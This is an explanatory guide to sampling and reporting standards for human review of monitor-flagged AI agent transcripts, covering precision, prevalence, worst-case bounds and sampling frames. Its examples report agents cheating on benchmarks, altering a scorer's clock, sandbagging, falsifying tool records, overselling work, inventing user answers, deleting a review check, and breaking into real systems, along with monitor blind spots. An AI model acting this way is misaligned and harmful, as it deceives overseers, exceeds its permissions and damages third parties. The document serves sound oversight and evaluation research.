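# Sampling and reporting standards for human review of flagged AI agent transcripts

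## Why people read flagged transcripts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by issuing commands or calling tools, receiving the results, and repeating the cycle until it finishes or uses up its budget. Every run produces a written record, or transcript. Organisations that test or deploy agents search these transcripts for worrying behaviour, such as cheating on a test or getting round a restriction. Software does most of the searching and flags some transcripts as suspicious, and people then read a sample of these to find out which suspicions are correct. What anyone can conclude from their reading depends on how they choose the sample and how they report it.

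A transcript is the record of a single agent run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, defines a transcript as including the initial task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. Other writers call these records logs, traces or trajectories.

A monitor is any automated method that reads transcripts and flags some of them. The simplest monitors search for words. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) built one that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to catch agents refusing their tasks. It found a few refusals but missed others because models phrase refusals in many ways. Most monitors are now language models that follow written instructions and return a score. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates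 AI models, the monitor gave each transcript a score between 0 and 1. The researchers then set a threshold at which it flagged 5% of the runs where the agent had done only its assigned work. A flag from such a monitor means only that the score passed the chosen threshold, so a person has to read the transcript to determine whether the agent misbehaved.

Reviewers can rarely read every transcript. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study. Semafor put the text at roughly 10,000 novels. The investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, using about $400,000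 in computing credits, and described those agents as often unreliable. According to Semafor, one agent did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious, and a second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern.

People read flagged transcripts in several kinds of work. One is alignment auditing, in which a language model probes a new model across many scenarios for unwanted behaviour. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes these audits as a growing part of testing before release. Another is red-teaming, in which people provoke misconduct on purpose. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, and that many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts sent to human teams came from red-team exercises. Researchers also read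 transcripts to validate the monitors themselves. Anyone can test a monitor on METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts, 2,690 of them checked by people. Finally, people who run benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, read transcripts to check whether the scores are valid. For *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, the researchers used a language model to help score all 1,300 runs for suspicion, from near 0 for honest engineering to 0.85 and above for a deliberate bypass of the grader in the submitted work.

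### Two checks of benchmark runs

The UK AI Security Institute's case study began with pass rates. The institute had run nine models on 71 security puzzles in which the agent must recover a hidden string of text, and each model attempted each puzzle ten times. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. A single run could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

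Staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten of the puzzles and noticed that some models refused the work, while others gave up and asked the user for help. They then used simple programs to measure how common these problems were. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were variants of an apology for not complying. These runs had been counted in B4's pass rate as failures of skill, although the model had never engaged with the puzzle.

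A modest amount of reading exposed a serious fault in the results, but it could not establish how common the subtler problems were. The institute ran its language-model scans on only a subset of the transcripts and spot-checked the output. Its staff said the review lacked a protocol for manual reading, with a sampling procedure that would put statistical bounds on how often a feature occurs across the full set.

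CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its past agent evaluations for cheating, where an agent found the answer somewhere it should not have looked or satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. There were too many runs to read them all, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this rare. Staff therefore built the monitor described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Several language models checked each transcript against a list of known cheats and rated their confidence in any suspected cheat from 1 to 10. An average of 5 or more counted as a detection.

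Early versions of the monitor were deliberately "overzealous". For instance, a reviewer model might flag every internet search. The reasoning was that people could discard false alarms but would miss any kind of cheating the monitor never flagged. Staff read the flagged cases, tightened the list, and ran the monitor again. People also confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

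CAISI found few runs in which an agent cheated successfully. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, it found four in which the agent had looked up the solution online. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, it found two runs that copied from a newer version of the code and five that passed the tests without a proper repair. That benchmark has 498 tasks, and CAISI had one run per task from at least five models, so these seven cases make up less than 0.3% of at least 2,490 runs. The true rate may be higher, since CAISI says its monitor could have missed some. The rate also depends heavily on how cheating is defined, because failed attempts were far more common. Every model CAISI tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the hidden string.

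### Counting the monitor's hits and errors

Suppose an organisation holds 100,000 transcripts, of which 200 contain the behaviour it is looking for. These are the real positives. Its monitor flags 1,000 transcripts, of which 160 are real positives and 840 are false positives, which don't contain the behaviour.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
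| Not flagged | 40 | 98,960 | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that are real positives (200 of 100,000, or 0.2%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real positives that the monitor flags (160 of 200, or 80%). Specificity is the share of real negatives that the monitor does not flag (98,960 of 99,800, or about 99.2%). The remaining 0.8% is the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are real positives (160 of 1,000, or 16%).

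In practice, an organisation starts with only the totals on the right, which it gets by counting flags. It has to read flagged transcripts to fill in the top row, and some unflagged ones to fill in the second. The 40 missed cases are among 99,000 unflagged transcripts, or about one in 2,475. A monitor can also miss obvious cases. METR describes a run in which the agent was supposed to make a program faster and instead altered the scorer's clock, so that measured times shrank a thousandfold. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

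Flags also differ in how likely they are to be real. In the hypothetical case, 70 of the 100 high-scoring flags are real, compared with 90 of the 900 lower-scoring ones. A high-scoring flag is therefore seven times as likely to be real, but the lower-scoring group contains more real flags in total.

### Why most flags are false when the behaviour is rare

The monitor in this example wrongly flags only about one in 119 harmless transcripts and correctly flags most of the harmful ones. Even so, 84% of its flags are false, because there are 99,800 harmless transcripts and only 200 harmful ones.

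Odds show the same thing in one step. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a given transcript is a real positive are 200 to 99,800, or 1 to 499. The monitor flags 80% of real positives and 0.84% of the rest, so a flag multiplies those odds by about 95. That is strong evidence. But 95 to 499 is still only about 1 to 5, which are the odds of 160 to 840 in the table. Written out in full, the rule (a form of Bayes' theorem) is:

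precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Keeping the same monitor and changing only the prevalence gives very different results for the people who have to read its flags.

| Prevalence | Real flags per 100,000 transcripts | False flags per 100,000 transcripts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 758 | 91% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 825 | 66% |
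| 0.2% | 160 | 840 | 16% |
| 0.02% | 16 | 842 | 2% |

As prevalence falls, the number of real flags shrinks while the number of false ones barely changes. With this monitor, most flags are false once prevalence drops below about 1%. Published rates fall on both sides of that threshold. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of overstating success at about the same rate. At 2%, two in three flags would be real, compared with about one in five at the rate of successful cheating that CAISI confirmed on SWE-bench Verified.

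Many monitors in use have a higher false-positive rate than the one in the example. METR estimated that its staff could handle a rate of around 5% during an evaluation, and at that setting its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking (cheating to obtain a high score) and 78% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). MALT contains 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking and 1,014 harmless runs that people had checked. On that mix, the reward-hacking monitor would raise about 90 real flags and 51 false ones, a precision of 64%. Among the example's 100,000 transcripts, where reward hacking is much rarer, the same monitor would raise 174 real flags and 4,990 false ones, a precision of just over 3%. METR cautions that the frequencies in MALT are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, and for the same reason a precision measured on such a collection does not apply to ordinary traffic.

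Newer models detect more of the misconduct. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests with a mixture of old and new models. The strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, again at a 5% false-positive rate. A news report on the study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives 98% for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, and it would be lower where misconduct is rarer. Better detection does little to raise precision. In the example of 100,000 transcripts, a monitor that caught all 200 real positives at a 5% false-positive rate would still raise 4,990 false flags. For even half the flags to be real, a monitor with the example's sensitivity would have to cut its errors on harmless transcripts from one in 119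 to one in 624.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. If the organisation kept only the 100 high-scoring flags, precision would rise from 16% to 70%, but sensitivity would fall from 80% to 35%, leaving 130 of the 200 real positives unflagged. Hall and Thompson also found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They judged the models they tested unsuited to work where nearly every case must be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is on average.

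Flagged transcripts are still the best place to look for cases, despite the false alarms. A random 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts would contain two real positives on average, while the 1,000 flagged ones contain 160. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read, so reading all 1,000 would take one person nearly 17 working weeks. A reader with three weeks would get through about 180, and the conclusions those 180 can support depend on how the reader sampled them.

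## Which claim a review is meant to support

Suppose the reader with three weeks draws 180 transcripts at random from the 1,000 flagged ones and confirms the behaviour in 29 of them. The reader can report that the behaviour occurred and that about 16% of the flags are correct. That is about 160 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts, so the behaviour occurs in at least about 160 of all 100,000. But the reader has opened none of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, so the true total could be 200 or 2,000.

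Reports often conflate five claims that need different evidence. The claims also differ in population, the full set of things a claim is about. All but the simplest usually need a probability sample, in which every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

| Claim | Population | Unit counted | In the example | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurred at least once | Any set of transcripts | A message, run or incident | True | One genuine transcript that a person has read and confirmed |
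| This share of flags is real | Everything that one monitor flagged at one threshold | A flag, here one per run | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | Readers' verdicts on a probability sample of the flags |
| This share of all transcripts is real | All transcripts, flagged or not | A run | 200 of 100,000 (0.2%) | Readers' verdicts on a probability sample that includes unflagged transcripts |
| The monitor misses this share | All real positives | A run with the behaviour | 40 of 200 (20%) | The same, with enough unflagged transcripts to turn up missed cases |
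| The behaviour did not occur, or occurred less often than a stated rate | All transcripts | The unit in the stated rate | "Did not occur" is false; "in under 0.3% of runs" is true | For a rate, a probability sample of all transcripts and readers of known reliability; for absence, a reading of every transcript that misses nothing |

A case can show that something happened at least once, no matter how it was found. In July 2026 a security alert about data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, led staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to one of the agents they were testing. The agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report* concludes that such behaviour is possible, but that AISI cannot yet say how likely it is in other settings. The transcript must still be genuine. In the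 Hugging Face incident, METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a tool call. In one, a command to print "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones.

The share of flags that are real changes with the monitor's threshold, so a report of precision has to state the threshold too.

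Some reports use the share of transcripts flagged to estimate how common the behaviour is. In the example, that would give 1%, five times the true rate. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the rates from its monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The rates are lower bounds only if the missed cases outnumber the false positives. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, but a lower bound is certain only when people have confirmed the cases it counts, as CAISI's staff did for successful cheating. Even so, CAISI asks readers to treat its charts as showing what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

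In the example, the 40 missed cases are 0.04% of the unflagged transcripts (the false omission rate) and 20% of the real positives, so "the monitor misses 0.04%" and "the monitor misses 20%" are both true. Anyone who reads the smaller figure without its denominator will think the monitor is far better than it is. The miss rate for known cases may also differ from the miss rate for all cases. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already found, and IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Both tests cover only cases that people noticed, which may be easier to detect than the rest.

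The hardest claim for a review to support is that a behaviour did not occur. According to IT Brief UK, no real conversation in five months of OpenAI's monitoring triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. This would show that no scheming took place only if the monitor reliably gave that level to scheming, which is difficult to establish without real examples. AISI makes a more cautious claim after manual review, saying that to the best of its knowledge no model cheated successfully in its published capability results. A reviewer who finds no cases in a probability sample can still put an upper limit on the rate, which depends on how many transcripts they checked and how reliably.

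### The population and the sampling frame

People usually want to know about a broad population, such as every run of an organisation's agents this year. But they can sample only from the transcripts they can list, and this list is called the sampling frame. It leaves out runs that were never logged or whose logs were deleted. If the list comes from the monitor's records, it also leaves out traffic that never reached the monitor.

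Even if reviewers read all 100,000 logged runs in the example without error, they would not learn how often the behaviour occurred in runs outside the frame. Suppose the organisation had another 10,000 runs that it never logged. If none of them contained the behaviour, the rate across all 110,000 runs would be 0.18%. If 1% did, it would be 0.27%, and if 10% did, it would be 1.1%.

The public dataset *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has a gap of this kind. It contains real coding sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool made by Entire.io and published their logs with their code, so it leaves out companies' private code. It also leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, because the tool publishes a log only when the user saves a change to the code. The captured sessions averaged 73.2 on a success score from 0 to 100 assigned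 by a language model. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. Misconduct could also be more common in abandoned sessions, since a user who catches an agent misbehaving may throw its work away.

A frame can also change quickly. *SWE-chat* held 6,000 sessions when it first appeared in April 2026 and almost 18,000 by September. Over the same period, the share of sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%. Part of that rise may be due to better agents, and the rest to a different mix of users and tools. A report that cites a rate from SWE-chat therefore needs to give the date of the release it used.

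Random selection does not correct for an unrepresentative sampling frame. OpenAI took a random subset of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had five recent models write new final replies. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour in those replies with its estimates from current use. It did so because older public conversations may produce different failures from private traffic, or the same failures at different rates.

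Lists of known incidents are narrower still. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards (the documents a company publishes about a new model) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. These counts reflect how much each company publishes as well as how its agents behave, so they are not a basis for comparing the companies.

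Investigators can sometimes measure the gap by checking the frame against a second record. In the Hugging Face incident, agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and OpenAI supplied most of the transcripts by searching for runs that used it. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were incomplete, so the investigators had a record of only a little over 90% of that activity. The check could not find agents that communicated only by other routes, because they would appear in neither record.

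### Messages, runs, tasks and incidents

The reported frequency of a behaviour depends on what the reviewers count. In AISI's incident, 10 of the 122 runs (8%) contained unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Those 10 runs contained 19 such actions, which AISI says were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. By model, nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) contained such actions, compared with one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

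The 10 runs are also weaker evidence of a general tendency than 10 unrelated runs would be. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. All 122 runs took place on two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The same problem arises on a larger scale in the Hugging Face incident. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, but this was all part of a single incident.

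Counting models instead of runs can make a behaviour look universal. In AISI's study of cheating, all five models tried to cheat. The Decoder reports per-run rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). A report could summarise these results as "every model cheats" or as "models cheat in roughly one run in ten". The claim about every model is also more likely to be true when there are more runs. A model that cheated in only 1% of runs would have a 99% chance of cheating at least once in 475 runs.

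A benchmark maintainer may find it more useful to count affected tasks than affected runs, because the number of tasks shows how much needs repair. CAISI found that at least five models passed tasks on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, without using the intended flaw. Several of them had found the same loopholes in the same few of the benchmark's 15 tasks. A user who wants to know how far the cheating inflated each model's score needs the number of affected runs.

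A monitor that flags individual messages can also produce many flags from one long run. Suppose the monitor in the example worked this way, and one real positive produced 50 correct flags while the other 999 flagged transcripts produced one each. Of the 1,049 flags, 209 would be real, so that single run would raise precision from 16% to 20%. Several runs can also belong to the same incident. If 100 of the 160 real flagged runs were part of one incident and the other 60 were each a separate incident, the organisation would have 61 incidents to investigate.

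The numerator and denominator of a rate also need the same unit. IT Brief UK's account of OpenAI's monitoring gives the total in "trajectories" and the moderate alerts in "conversations". If a conversation can contain several trajectories, dividing the alerts by the total gives neither the rate per trajectory nor the rate per conversation.

### Transluce's study of coding sessions

Zhang led an August 2026 study at Transluce, a research organisation that makes software for analysing transcripts, to measure how often coding agents misbehave in real use. The study counted sessions and looked for two behaviours: overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a review or check without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant, for example blatant and persistent,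 or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

The published cases are enough to show that both behaviours occur. In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but its broken question tool returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each, saved them as the user's decisions, and admitted this only when the user asked where the answers had come from. In another, an automatic check stopped an agent from making changes itself, and the agent deleted the trigger for the check.

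The rates came from two sources, SWE-chat and Transluce's own use of coding agents.

| Behaviour | Source | Sessions judged | Severe | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | SWE-chat | 4,990 | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| Monitor evasion | Transluce | 3,671 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Overselling | SWE-chat | 4,788 | 1.8% | 34.7% |
| Overselling | Transluce | 3,627 | 0.1% | 5.7% |

The study's summary gives a rate of around 2% of 8,600 sessions for each behaviour, but those rates come from SWE-chat alone. Across both sources, the severe rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour. Neither figure is a rate for coding agents in general, because SWE-chat's users are volunteers and the other sessions all come from one organisation. Baumann and colleagues cite 1.9% and 1.8% as rates for SWE-chat sessions, but their paper is on the September release, which has more than three times as many sessions as Zhang's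 team judged.

Claude Opus 5, a language model, gave the verdicts by following written instructions. The researchers refined these instructions on 100 randomly chosen runs, spot-checking cases the judge called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small human-labelled set. They then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict, and reviewed the disagreements. Most of this work looked for false positives, so it could reveal little about severe cases the judge had missed. Zhang says lies by omission were especially hard to catch. The study gives no precision or sensitivity for the final judge.

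The charts include 95% confidence intervals, ranges calculated so that 95% of them would contain the true rate if the sampling were repeated many times. The usual formula gives about 1.5% to 2.3% for severe evasion in SWE-chat and 1.4% to 2.2% for severe overselling. Of the five claims, these intervals bear mainly on the share of all transcripts that are real cases, but they describe the share that the judge called severe, because the formula treats every verdict as correct. If the judge wrongly called one harmless session in 200 severe, about 25 of its roughly 95 severe evasion verdicts would be false. The rate of correct verdicts would then be 1.4%, just below the interval. The intervals do not give the precision of the judge's flags or the share of cases it missed. The 0.0% in Transluce's own sessions does not establish that severe evasion never happened there, because the judge could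 have missed cases.

The formula also assumes the sessions are independent, but they were not, since one user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half the total. Without those 41 sessions, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%, well outside the interval. Zhang suggests this user's sessions may have stood out because they contained explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no review to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%. The low rate at Transluce may partly reflect fewer rules about code review.

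Zhang warns against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. In SWE-chat, the judge found overselling in 62% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7. These samples are small, but larger ones would narrow the intervals without making the tasks or users comparable. About 79% of the sessions judged for evasion used Claude Opus 4.6, so the overall rate mostly describes that model with the people who happened to use it. Zhang writes that a fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model.

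## What a hand-picked sample can and cannot show

Reviewers short of time often choose flagged transcripts by hand. They might open those with the most alarming summaries, the shortest ones, or those from a task they already know. This produces a convenience sample, in which nobody can calculate each transcript's chance of being selected.

Suppose a reviewer in the example picks 40 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts this way, reads them carefully, and finds that all 40 are false positives. The reviewer now knows that the monitor made at least 40 mistakes, but has learned nothing about the other 960 flags, of which 160 are real.

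### What confirmed and rejected flags prove

One confirmed case is enough to show that the behaviour occurred, even if every other flag is a false positive. Rejecting a flag shows only that this flag was wrong, so a reviewer would have to reject all 1,000 to show that none of the flagged transcripts contained the behaviour.

A count of confirmed cases is a minimum that further searching can raise. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, put the count at three in a letter asking whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents.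 The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a count of four, which came from a far larger search. The total was therefore higher than three, and it could also be higher than four.

A minimum count of incidents is enough for some decisions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes asking outside testers to agree to certain precautions if they work with unreleased models whose cyber safeguards have been relaxed. Anthropic could see that the incidents that prompted this request called for a response without knowing how often such incidents happen.

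Rejected flags also give a minimum number of false positives. The 40 rejections show that at least 4% of the 1,000 flags are false, while the true figure is 84%. Based on the rejections alone, up to 960 flags could be real, so "many of these flags are false" and "many of these flags are real" can both be true. Most flags are false whenever the behaviour is rare, so finding many false ones is weak evidence that there are no real cases.

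Hand-picked false positives are still useful for fixing a monitor, as they were when CAISI's staff tightened their list of known cheats. For that purpose, a few clear examples of each kind of mistake may be more useful than a representative sample.

### How many real positives could there be?

The limits follow from simple counting. Let N be the number of flags, k the number that readers confirmed, and f the number they rejected. That leaves N − k − f flags unread. If every unread flag is false, the total number of real positives is k. If every unread flag is real, the total is k + (N − k − f), which is N − f. So:

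k ≤ number of real positives ≤ N − f

Economists call limits of this kind worst-case bounds, and Charles Manski developed them for problems such as surveys with missing answers. They hold however the reviewer chose the transcripts, provided the verdicts are correct. A transcript the reviewer can't decide on should count towards neither k nor f, because it could still belong to either.

| Flags read | Confirmed (k) | Rejected (f) | Fewest real positives | Most real positives |
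|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 960 |
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 28 | 988 |
| 180 | 29 | 151 | 29 | 849 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 840 | 160 | 160 |

The gap between the limits always equals the number of unread flags, so each transcript read narrows it by one, whatever the verdict. Even a reviewer who rejected 500 flags in a row could not, on this basis alone, rule out 500 real positives among the unread flags.

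The row with 28 confirmed cases shows the opposite error. This reviewer picked 40 of the 100 high-scoring flags, 70% of which are real, and confirmed 28. Reporting a precision of 70% for the whole set would overstate the true precision more than fourfold.

Random selection gives much tighter limits from the same amount of reading. If a reviewer drew 40 of the 1,000 flags at random and all were false, the 95% upper limit on precision would be near 7%, or about 70 real positives, compared with 960 for a hand-picked sample. The limit is tighter because a random sample is unlikely to contain only false flags when many of the flags are real. At the example's true precision of 16%, only about one in 1,200 random samples of 40 would be all false. When 40 hand-picked flags all turn out false, the way the reviewer picked them is a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

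These limits apply only to the flagged transcripts. A reviewer who has rejected 40 transcripts and read no others can say only that the full set of 100,000 contains between 0 and 99,960 real positives.

### From "the flags we read were false" to "there is no real problem"

People who read a hand-picked sample of flags and find them all false sometimes conclude that there is no real problem, an inference that needs at least four premises.

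1. The readers judged the 40 flags correctly. The example assumes that they did, but one real case that they wrongly rejected would refute the conclusion.
2. The unread flags are false too. In the example, 160 of the 960 are real.
3. The unflagged transcripts contain no cases. In the example, they contain 40.
4. Any real problem would appear as the behaviour the readers were looking for, in the transcripts that the organisation holds. An agent could have misbehaved in an unlogged run, or in a way that the readers' definition left out.

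Carefully reading the 40 transcripts supports only the premise that the verdicts on those 40 are correct. The other premises need separate evidence, and the one about the unread flags is easy to overlook because those flags don't appear in the argument.

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the reviewer was to find a real case if there were any. Suppose the reviewer chose the 40 shortest transcripts, and any real cases were in long ones. All 40 would be false flags whether the other 960 contained no real cases or hundreds. A random sample of 40 would very rarely contain no real cases if there were hundreds, so finding none would be evidence that there were not hundreds.

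The same issue arises in larger arguments about AI risk. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, points out that many of the later claims depend on this one. Those claims use the lack of observed misconduct as evidence that the risk is low, which works only if Anthropic would probably have observed misconduct had it occurred. Anthropic states this premise openly and argues for it, but the blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic failed to notice the break-ins during its own evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old transcripts.

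A reviewer who wants to keep the conclusion therefore has to give a reason why the unread flags should resemble the ones already read.

### "We read the worst-looking flags first"

If the 40 most suspicious flags were all false, it is reasonable to worry even less about the rest, as long as a lower-ranked flag is never more likely to be real than a higher-ranked one.

Even if the ranking is sound, finding 40 false flags at the top doesn't rule out real positives among the 960 unread flags. A sound ranking means the unread flags are on average no more likely to be real than the top 40. But all 40 could still be false by chance if each had up to about a 7% probability of being real. At that rate, nearly 70 of the unread flags could be real. Without further assumptions, reading the top 40 gives about the same upper limit on the number of real positives as reading a random 40.

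A reviewer who knew how steeply precision falls as the score drops could set a tighter limit for the lower-scoring flags. In the example, a high-scoring flag is seven times as likely to be real as a lower-scoring one. If the reviewer could rely on that ratio, the limit would fall from 7% to about 1%. But the reviewer could learn the ratio only by reading a probability sample of both groups, and the ratio might not hold for a new model or a new set of tasks.

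The defence fails in the example because only 30 of the 100 highest-scoring flags are false, so the top 40 could not all be false. A reviewer who rejected 40 "worst-looking" flags must have ranked them by something other than the monitor's score, perhaps by how alarming the monitor's summaries sounded. The reviewer would have to test that ranking by reading some flags from the bottom and checking that they were real less often than those at the top.

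Rankings can also be wrong about a whole type of case. METR's monitor gave a 0 to the agent that had altered the scorer's clock. If a monitor doesn't detect that kind of cheating, reviewers who read from the top of the ranking down will keep missing it, however carefully they read.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude shows how much a ranking can discard. As thezvi describes it, monitors first flag suspicious activity. A second stage then filters out common false positives and summarises the rest, so that researchers see the most concerning actions. The researchers read around 50 records a week. The second stage reduced false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives.

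Suppose a filter like this kept 40% of the real flags in the 1,000-flag example. It would leave 64 of the 160 real flags and about five of the 840 false ones. Researchers who read everything left would find that more than 90% of it was real, and might conclude that the monitoring was working very well, even though the filter had discarded 96 real cases. thezvi thinks such losses are probably tolerable if they are close to random, because a recurring problem would still appear often enough for someone to notice. Losses are dangerous when the filter drops the same kind of case every time.

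### "All the false flags have the same cause"

A reviewer may notice that the 40 false flags share a simple cause. For example, early versions of CAISI's monitor could flag every internet search. If all 40 transcripts contained a harmless search for software documentation and nothing else of concern, the reviewer might suspect that the other 960 flags had the same cause.

This could settle the matter, but only if the reviewer showed that every unread flag has the harmless cause and that no transcript with that cause also contains the behaviour.

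A program can often check for the cause without anyone reading the transcripts. Suppose it finds that the monitor flagged 700 of the 1,000 transcripts, including the 40 that the reviewer read, only because of a documentation search. If none of the 700 contains the behaviour, the maximum number of real positives falls from 960 to 300. This takes very little reading, but the 300 unexplained flags could still include all 160 real positives, so someone would have to read those transcripts.

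It is harder to show that the 700 are harmless, because a run flagged for something innocent may still contain misconduct elsewhere. For example, an agent might trigger the flag by looking up documentation, then copy a leaked answer an hour later. If the monitor recorded only the lookup as its reason, a program that sorts flags by reason would put this run among the harmless ones.

The reviewer therefore needs a check that covers the whole of each transcript. The reviewer could correct the monitor and run it again on all 700, but this would catch only what the corrected monitor can detect. The reviewer could also read a random sample of the 660 that nobody has opened, which gives an upper limit on how many are real. If the cause is in fact present in every flag and does rule out the behaviour, the reviewer can reject them all without reading each one, for example when a logging fault made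 the monitor flag empty transcripts.

### "The choice was as good as random"

Reviewers may also argue that their sample should be as good as a random one because they had no particular reason for choosing these flags. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) explains precisely what this requires.

Give each of the 1,000 flags two marks. The first is 1 if the reviewer read the transcript and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the flag is real and 0 if it is false. Meng calls the correlation between the two marks the data defect correlation, written ρ. It is negative if the reviewer tended to avoid real flags, positive if the reviewer tended to find them, and zero if the choice was unrelated to whether they were real. With n as the number of flags read, p as the precision of the whole set, and σ as the standard deviation of the second mark, which is √(p × (1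 − p)), the error is:

share real among the flags read − share real among all flags = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

This is an exact identity, so it holds however the reviewer chose the sample. For the hand-picked 40, the left side is 0 − 0.16, or −0.16. On the right, √(960 ÷ 40) is 4.90 and σ is √(0.16 × 0.84), or 0.367. That makes ρ about −0.09.

Correlations run from −1 to 1, so −0.09 is very weak, yet it was enough to keep all 160 real positives out of the sample. In a random draw from 1,000 flags, the correlation would rarely be exactly zero, but it would typically be only about 0.03 in either direction.

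The formula also gives the correlation that would produce 40 false flags at other levels of precision.

| True precision | Real positives among the 1,000 flags | Correlation that leaves all 40 false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | −0.02 |
| 7% | 70 | −0.06 |
| 16% | 160 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 500 | −0.20 |
| 96% | 960 | −1.00 |

Precision would be 96% if every unread flag were real, which is the worst-case limit given earlier. To rule out a precision of 16%, the reviewer would need a reason to believe that the correlation was closer to zero than −0.09. The hand-picked sample can't provide one, because the correlation depends on the unread flags.

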